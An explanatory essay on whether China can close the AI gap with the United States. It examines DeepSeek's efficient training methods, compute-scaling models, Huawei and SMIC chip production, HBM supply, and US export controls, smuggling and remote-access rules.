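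Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who say that they need American chips, though they have the same interest in saying so as the speakers at AGI-Next. Motives can't settle the matter, however, and the two sides still disagree on five points:

1. Whether efficient training can make up for fewer chips. Many Chinese writers offer DeepSeek as proof that it can, while Amodei and Heim say that whoever has more chips gains more from the same methods.
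2. How large the chip gap is and whether it will last. Supporters of controls expect it to grow as training needs millions of chips, while Di expects China to go on the offensive in chips within five years.
3. How far followers can catch up through open weights, research papers and distillation. Anthropic thinks Washington can close much of this route, while Brundage sees no secret that anyone could protect forever.
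4. How many months Chinese models trail the frontier. Estimates by Chinese insiders alone run from three months to two years.
5. Whether a lead of months could be decisive. Amodei thinks it might become durable if AI speeds up its own development, while Dan Wang and Graylin expect rivals to catch up before the leader could use it to dominate them.

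## Whether efficient training makes up for fewer chips

DeepSeek's savings were large, but most came from methods that American companies could also use on bigger clusters. Better methods shorten the time a follower needs to match a given model, but they don't remove the leader's advantage in compute.

### How DeepSeek made V3 cheap to train and run

V3 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers through dozens of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. The feed-forward networks hold most of the weights, and most of DeepSeek's compute savings came from them.

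In an ordinary model, every token passes through all of these weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers divide each feed-forward network into many small ones, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. According to V3's technical report (DeepSeek, 2024), a router scores every expert on how well it suits the token, and the model adds up the outputs of the highest-scoring experts in proportion to their scores. Other experts, called shared experts, process every token. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, for any one token.

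If the router in such a model keeps favoring the same experts, the chips that hold those experts are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers used to penalize uneven use during training, but a strong penalty made the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustable number to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowered the number for experts that had too much work and raised it for those that had too little. This number affects which experts the router selects, but not how much their outputs count.

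Multi-head latent attention saves memory, mainly when people use the model. To compare a new token with all the earlier ones, a transformer normally stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token. In a long text, these lists (the "KV cache") take up much of a chip's memory. V3 compresses the key and value for each token into a single shorter list, which it stores and uses to process new tokens.

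DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and recent Nvidia chips can process them about twice as fast, but rounding errors can build up and ruin a training run. DeepSeek said it was the first to show that 8-bit training worked for an extremely large model.

The H800's main weakness was its slow links to other chips. This especially affects a mixture-of-experts model, because its experts are spread across different chips and tokens have to move between them. DeepSeek wrote software that moves the data while the chips are calculating, so they rarely wait for it. This is the best example of an efficiency gain that the chip controls encouraged, though it would be useful on any large cluster.

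### How R1 learned from groups of answers

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The usual method needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score as a baseline for judging each answer. DeepSeek avoided the second network by using a method called group relative policy optimization. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and the group's average serves as the expected score. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

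Suppose the model writes 16 solutions to a math problem and four are correct. Correct solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution then gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time, and building that model is the expensive part.

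In its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek put the cost of this further training at $294,000, about a twentieth of what it reported for V3. Reviews such as *LLMs4All* (2025) credit R1 with matching OpenAI's o1 at a significantly lower training cost. OpenAI has never published o1's training cost, so nobody outside the company can check the comparison.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

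Training takes about six operations per active weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. V3 has 37 billion active weights and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it used roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 55 days on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 chip-hours teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on the final stages, for a total of 2.788 million. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which puts the cost at $5.576 million.

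Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months before V3, took 30.84 million H100 hours to train. That is 11 times as many chip-hours as V3 took, and they considered V3 as good or better. Llama is not a mixture of experts, so it uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, which is also 11 times as many as V3 uses. The two models were trained on about the same amount of text, so nearly all of the saving in chip-hours came from using fewer weights per token. Each chip completed a little over 300 trillion useful operations per second in both training runs. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling seem to have let it match, but not exceed, Meta's speed per chip while using chips with slower links.

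A mixture of experts doesn't always save this much. Sanderson and colleagues caution that other differences between the models also affect the comparison with Llama, and they put more trust in an experiment in which a mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary one. One of DeepSeek's earlier models matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40 percent of the compute, only a 2.5-fold gain. Google researchers had used the design in language models in 2017, and Meta could have chosen it for Llama. V3's training therefore looks more efficient next to Llama's than it would next to that of an American model with the same design.

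The $5.576 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data, which would include any failed attempts. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. A company that develops models needs its chips all year, and renting 2,048 of them at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million a year. DeepSeek also used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the figure doesn't include that model's training.

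DeepSeek disclosed most of this, but people who quote the figure often leave it out. Qi Dapeng, for example, presented the figure as the cost of building V3. It is closer to what a company would pay to repeat the training run if it already had DeepSeek's methods, data and engineers.

### How DeepSeek used its savings in V4

By the same calculation, training V4 Pro, with 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion tokens, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as V3. The smaller V4 Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴, three-quarters as many as V3. According to DeepSeek's V4 report, the Flash base model still beat the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most of the company's internal tests. This is good evidence that training has become more efficient, though better training data may account for part of the gain.

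The largest savings are in handling long texts. In some of V4's layers, the model merges the stored entries of several neighboring tokens into one, then uses only the merged entries that seem most relevant to each new token. In other layers, it merges far more tokens into each entry and uses all the merged entries. It also keeps uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens. In a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27 percent as many operations per new token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much cache.

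V4 Pro probably needs more operations than V3.2 to answer a short question, because it activates 49 billion weights instead of 37 billion, but it saves the most on AI agents, which work through long records of their own actions. DeepSeek also stores the experts' weights as 4-bit numbers, and it used Muon, a different rule for adjusting the weights, because the model learned faster with it. A new way of overlapping calculation with communication made V4 run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary use, on both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. This helps with the problem Lin Junyang described, that Chinese companies use up their chips serving customers.

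Even as its methods improved, DeepSeek increased its training compute threefold in 16 months, or a little more than twofold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs at probably more than 10²⁶ operations, at least ten times V4 Pro's. If that trend has continued, DeepSeek has fallen further behind in training compute.

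### When the leader uses the same methods

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), published a year before DeepSeek-V3, models how cheaper training affects competition between unequal rivals. In the model, hardware determines how many operations a developer gets for its money, and methods determine how much performance it gets from those operations. As both improve, a given level of performance becomes cheaper (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect).

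If the leader can use 10²⁶ operations to train a model and the follower can use 10²⁵, a method that makes training ten times as efficient lets the follower match the leader's old model. But the leader can use the method too, which gives it the equivalent of 10²⁷ operations, still ten times the follower's effective compute. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Almost anyone could then afford to train one, but $5 was not enough to train a frontier model.

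This argument formalizes the reply that Amodei and Heim gave to DeepSeek's admirers. It assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop these assumptions. Leading companies have raised their budgets faster than others and have become less willing to publish their methods. Both changes widen the gap, though published or stolen model weights narrow it.

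DeepSeek's openness complicates the Chinese argument. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them on far more chips, and those companies publish little in return. Liang may be right that DeepSeek loses nothing commercially by publishing, but publishing doesn't help China catch up with the United States.

The leader's larger effective compute is worth less if performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a hundred times more compute would barely improve on that, and followers can catch up. In a direct contest, however, even a small advantage can matter a lot, as when a trading program slightly faster than its rivals may take most of the profit. The value of a tenfold compute advantage therefore depends on whether the most important uses of AI are more like reading digits or more like trading.

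### Diminishing returns

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. They measure performance by loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text, and use a formula that other researchers had fitted to real models:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can lower. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the loss above that floor, so a leader with ten times the compute is always ahead by 30 percent of an amount that keeps shrinking.

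They then compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Each year, hardware becomes 1.4 times as good and methods 2.8 times as good for both. With these numbers, the leader's advantage grows for a little over three years and then shrinks slowly. By their formula, it is still more than two-fifths of its peak size ten years after the start. With an older estimate of how much compute helps, the peak comes after about ten years. Chinese companies have much larger budgets than $1,000 and keep raising them, so they should be closer to the leader throughout.

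Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens quickly approached the best models at any price on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models of a fixed size with the leaders, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow, and they called the data inconclusive. They also doubt that their argument holds for AI that learns by trial and error instead of imitating human text, or in contests that a small advantage can decide. The first exception covers much recent progress, including R1.

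*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by all three and others, raises a more basic objection. It proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100 percent, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. On most measures without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

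The gap between the same two models can therefore shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose the follower's model fails at 2 percent of the steps in a long task and the leader's at 1 percent. Their accuracy differs by one percentage point, and the follower's model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps, compared with 69 for the leader's. If both cut their error rates tenfold, the difference in accuracy falls to a tenth of a point, but the task lengths rise to about 346 and 693 steps. Users will hardly notice the difference on short jobs, but the leader's model will have a bigger lead in the length of project it can run by itself.

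Fogelson and colleagues apply this to export controls. If a capability has a natural limit, the controls only delay the follower, provided that the follower's hardware and methods keep improving exponentially. The controls can preserve a lasting gap when there is no such limit. If AGI means matching people across most mental tasks, it is a fixed level, so this research supports the Chinese claim that others would reach it too. But the first country to reach it would have advanced further by then, and being ahead might matter more in hacking or war than having passed a certain level.

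### Methods that work best at large scale

A more efficient training method may also help the leader more than the follower. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that methods for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the sources of this gain.

The researchers first removed newer components from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. With all of them, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

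The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, up to 29 million weights. The transformer's efficiency advantage grew from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10²² operations, and estimated that the switch to transformers had made training 352 times as efficient. Another factor of 3.7 came from the discovery in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on, a mistake that wastes a larger share of computation at larger scale. Everything else the researchers counted contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it, measured in logarithms.

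They estimate that a developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations might have gained only a factor of 20 from the progress of those years. On average, then, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the gain from the same innovations by about 2.3. If new methods follow this pattern, they help a leader with ten times the compute more than they help the follower, and the simple version of the model by Pilz and colleagues understates the leader's advantage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the remaining factor of 2.6 to about 9 percent a year, far slower than the usual estimates of progress in methods.

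This disadvantages universities and small companies more than it does DeepSeek. V3's training run was about 250 times as large as the runs in that extrapolation, so DeepSeek already had enough compute to benefit from both changes. A method that helps only above 10²⁵ operations would be a bigger problem for DeepSeek.

Researchers disagree about which methods depend on scale. Sanderson and colleagues say that mixture of experts, DeepSeek's most important method, does, and they think it works best above 10²³ operations. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues assume that it doubles efficiency at every scale. Sanderson's team also tested some methods on very small models. The methods they expected to work at any scale together improved efficiency by up to 3.5 times. The ones they expected to need scale made the smallest models worse and neither helped nor hurt somewhat larger ones. These results fit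 their theory but don't show the large gains it predicts at large scale. Sanderson's team concludes that restrictions on chips can slow progress but not stop it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the historical pattern may also be partly a result of developers finding methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Engineers with few chips would then have a reason to look instead for methods that get more out of limited computing power. This is the best theoretical support for the Chinese claim that scarcity encourages invention, but the paper offers it only as a possibility. DeepSeek's record doesn't settle the matter, because the company developed software for slowly linked chips but also chose a design that may work best at large scale.

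These findings depend on a long extrapolation from small experiments. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about 100,000 times fewer than the training runs they are meant to explain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in how the designs scale is 25 percent larger or smaller, but they can't rule out that the pattern changes at larger sizes.

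Ho thinks better data explains a large part of the progress. His best guess about the speed of progress would imply that V3 is a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs don't look different enough to account for that. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. They warn that large models may benefit less from carefully chosen text, and that newer designs have mattered mainly by letting developers use more compute without the training breaking down.

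If data matters this much, a follower with few chips has a better chance of catching up. Selecting and writing good examples takes money and skilled people, which China has, though producing synthetic data also takes chips. Liang's researchers were already labeling data in 2026.

### From a shortage of compute to a lag in months

A lead in AI can be described as the ratio of the two sides' effective compute or as the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If better training methods benefit both sides equally, the ratio stays the same, but faster improvement shortens the time. Chinese officials and scholars are referring to the time when they say that leads are short.

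*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* brings together three estimates of how fast algorithms improve, including Amodei's. All three imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a closer agreement than the evidence justifies. Ho found estimates of the yearly gain ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess for Epoch AI is tenfold a year, including gains from the later stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

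The table shows how long a follower with constant compute would need to match the leader's current model through better methods alone, if it got every improvement immediately. Liang's estimate of a twentieth of America's compute corresponds to the last column.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute | Lag with a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 52 months |
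| 4-fold | 20 months | 26 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 16 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 9 months |

A follower with a twentieth of the leader's chips therefore need not be many years behind, and by Ho's best guess the lag is a little over a year. The Chinese argument is right to that extent, but the follower is still behind in every row of the table. To shorten the lag further, it needs more compute, even faster progress in methods, or some way of learning from the leader's models.

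DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind in reasoning, which is less than any figure in the table. Part of the difference may be because the estimate covers only reasoning and because DeepSeek's own compute has grown. But if the estimate is even roughly right, efficient training probably does not fully explain how closely Chinese companies have followed.

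## How large the chip gap is and whether it will last

Liang gave his figure of a twentieth in a remark at a private meeting. Sales and customs records are a firmer guide to how many chips each country has. They suggest that China's overall shortage of compute is smaller than he said, though DeepSeek's own shortage may be larger.

### How much compute each country has

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. China's share includes the chips it makes itself. Epoch AI counts compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 at 8-bit arithmetic counts as two.

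These figures show where chips are, but their owners or users may be elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and said it had fallen over time. This count leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch's median estimate made up another 3 percent, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, for which nobody has published a good total.

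The gap between individual companies can be much larger, because American compute is concentrated. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the compute tracked in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They rent much of it to laboratories such as OpenAI, whose computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Elon Musk's xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the leaked transcript is right, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips five months later, around a thirtieth as much, which is within Lin Junyang's range of 10 to 100. Alibaba and ByteDance have more chips than DeepSeek, but also many more users to serve.

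Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that it cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

Spending plans also favor the American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for 2026, while Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it planned to spend over $53 billion across three years. The American figure covers everything the four companies build, including Amazon's warehouses, while Alibaba's covers only cloud and AI infrastructure. Still, the four American companies planned to spend, on average, about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. American companies also earn more from AI customers,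 which helps pay for the spending. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### What limits Chinese chip production

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies mainly on the Shanghai company SMIC to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that they will amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips, but these amount to 23 million H100-equivalents because each is much faster. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 percent within Epoch's range of uncertainty.

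China's disadvantage starts with chipmaking equipment. The most advanced chipmakers print circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and export restrictions keep those machines out of China. SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, while the process that the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030 and doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before then.

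SMIC also gets fewer working chips out of each silicon wafer. Defects fall roughly at random, and one can ruin the whole die, the piece of silicon it lands on, so large dies fail more often. If a wafer averaged 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 45 percent of 400-square-millimeter dies would have none, compared with only 26 percent of 665-square-millimeter dies. This is probably why Huawei used two dies of about the smaller size in its newer 950, after using two of about the larger size in its 910C. Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes eight months to go from bare wafer to finished processor, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC.

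Even so, SMIC can probably make more processor dies than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month and Ascend's needs at 20,000 at most.

The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. An AI chip has to fetch a model's weights repeatedly, and without fast memory it sits idle much of the time. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects these to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch thinks Chinese-made HBM will supply 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, with about 510,000 more using stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

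The other 750,000 are 950PRs, which use slower memory instead of HBM. This is a sensible compromise, because the 950PR is meant for reading a user's prompt, which mostly requires computation. Writing the reply requires faster memory, so Huawei designed the 950DT for it. The 950DT has similar memory bandwidth to the H100, which came out in 2022, but about half its 8-bit speed.

Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic, but Epoch assumes it costs twice as much ($40,000 versus $20,000). At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar but offers the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei may therefore be fairly competitive at running models whose speed depends on memory bandwidth, if it can make enough chips.

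Software is the last obstacle. Engineers have spent years adapting their programs to CUDA, Nvidia's software for using its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

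The chip gap may be narrowing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. But Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

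### What Washington and Beijing allow

The United States bans the sale to China of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations. Since January 2026, it has considered license applications case by case for the H200, a chip from the older Hopper generation. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers. A laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must prevent unauthorized users from accessing the chips remotely. The government also collects a 25 percent tariff.

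Beijing has been the greater obstacle to H200 sales. In July, after months of holding back, it told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy some, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to temporarily relieve the shortage of training chips but still aimed for self-sufficiency. A week later, the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American license was thought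 to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's total data center revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion. The Russian site CNews reported in November that hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in (*Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге*, 2026). That number is probably too high, since $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each.

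### Smuggled and rented chips

China has obtained far more compute through smuggling than through H200 licenses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had received 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of its total compute, with a 90 percent chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch averaged two estimates. One started from indictments and press reports of missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the amount each was likely to sell. Both depend on guesses about activity that people try to hide, so the range matters as much as the median.

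Two cases account for most of the reported total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, most of them bound for China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents compute to Chinese customers, appears to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it imported. Trade records offer some independent support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

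Renting chips abroad was generally legal until November 2026. A Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia on Blackwells that it couldn't legally buy. A rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know that the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent company. The threshold is the computing power of about 760 H100s. Data centers that already have such customers must get a license within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or risk losing access to American chips.

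The same rule requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had already told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Not all of that would be Chinese demand, but even the lower figure is more than three times the $12 billion that Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026. Renting may therefore have become China's largest source of new compute. The rule's effect will depend on how strictly Washington enforces it. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) suggests that Chinese companies are worried.

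### The case that the shortage is temporary

Chinese optimists expect their own industry to fill the gap. Di Dongsheng expects this to take about five years, while Liang thought chip production would hold China back for about three. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations. It also links more chips together. Its SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, connects up to 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that Western analysts pay too much attention to single chips and too little to the systems Huawei builds from them.

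This approach suits mixture-of-experts models, because a large system can spread the experts over many weak chips. But any two chips in Nvidia's rack can communicate at full speed, while messages between distant chips in a SuperPoD have to share connections with other traffic. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows the SuperPoD down.

Another argument is that Chinese developers will adapt their models to Chinese chips. DeepSeek's V4 already runs on both Huawei and Nvidia chips. Epoch agrees that this adaptation could become self-reinforcing, because developers who push the hardware to its limits expose faults that Huawei can then fix, and because Chinese companies are more willing than American ones to share their designs. But Epoch thinks the process has barely started.

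Electricity is China's clearest advantage. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, considerably more than data centers with Nvidia's newer chips, but China has enough power to tolerate that. Power can't make up for a shortage of chips, though. At Horinger's rate, all the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than 2 gigawatts, which China can easily supply. The advantage would matter if American companies had more chips than they could power. A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030 for this reason, if it also masters extreme ultraviolet lithography by then.

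### The case that the gap is growing

The total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If China's supply only doubled each year, its share of the new computing power would fall by a fifth annually. The optimists, who count China's chips, and the pessimists, who compare them with America's, can therefore both point to real trends.

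Epoch's forecasts for Huawei depend mostly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch assumes that CXMT raises its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and that Huawei's share of that production falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese chip designers grow. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM also falls, from 52 to 44 percent.

| Scenario | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia's |
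|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The 1 percent forecast probably understates what Huawei will make. It leaves out chips without HBM, which are half of this year's units, although Huawei's published plans don't include any more of them. It also measures only computing power, and in memory bandwidth Huawei would reach 3.2 percent.

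Comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out other companies on both sides. Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design Chinese chips. But Google's chips added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

By 2028, memory should be less of a problem for Huawei and slow chips a bigger one. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73-fold to 11-fold, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from about threefold to ninefold. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuitry to get around SMIC's limits, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, using TSMC's denser process.

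The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes further and claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. That doesn't fit Epoch's figures, in which a hundred times this year's output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The same article warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales so far are closer to 100,000.

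Forecasts to 2028 are based on factories and designs that companies have already planned, so a gap of at least tenfold in chip production seems very likely until then. The years after 2030 are much harder to predict. American investors could lose interest in AI before 2030, which would narrow the gap even without a Chinese breakthrough.

### Whether the controls backfired

Critics say the chip controls pushed Chinese engineers to invent more efficient methods and gave Huawei a market that Nvidia would otherwise have kept. The efficiency claim is hard to test because methods were improving quickly everywhere. If the controls had caused a large extra gain, V3 should have been much cheaper than the trend predicted, but by Amodei's and Heim's calculations it was close to the trend.

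The French company Mistral, which faced no chip controls, had released an open mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, so V3's use of that design did not require a chip shortage. DeepSeek's software for the H800's slow links is a better example for the critics.

A better test would compare Chinese and American open models from before and after the H800 ban of October 2023, to see whether Chinese methods began to improve faster at the same amount of compute. But DeepSeek was only founded in 2023, so talented new engineers could also explain a speedup. Comparing Chinese laboratories that have many chips with those that have few would help separate the effect of scarce chips from that of new talent.

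The November rule may provide a cleaner test. Some Chinese laboratories will lose rented chips in early 2027 while others keep chips of their own. If scarcity leads to invention, the laboratories that lose chips should soon get more out of each remaining chip than the others do. If they just release weaker models later, the critics' argument will look much less convincing.

Even if scarcity improved Chinese methods, that wouldn't show that the controls backfired. With a seventh of America's compute, China would need methods seven times as efficient to make up the difference, and DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them too. Engineers who work around poor hardware also have less time for other research, as in DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips.

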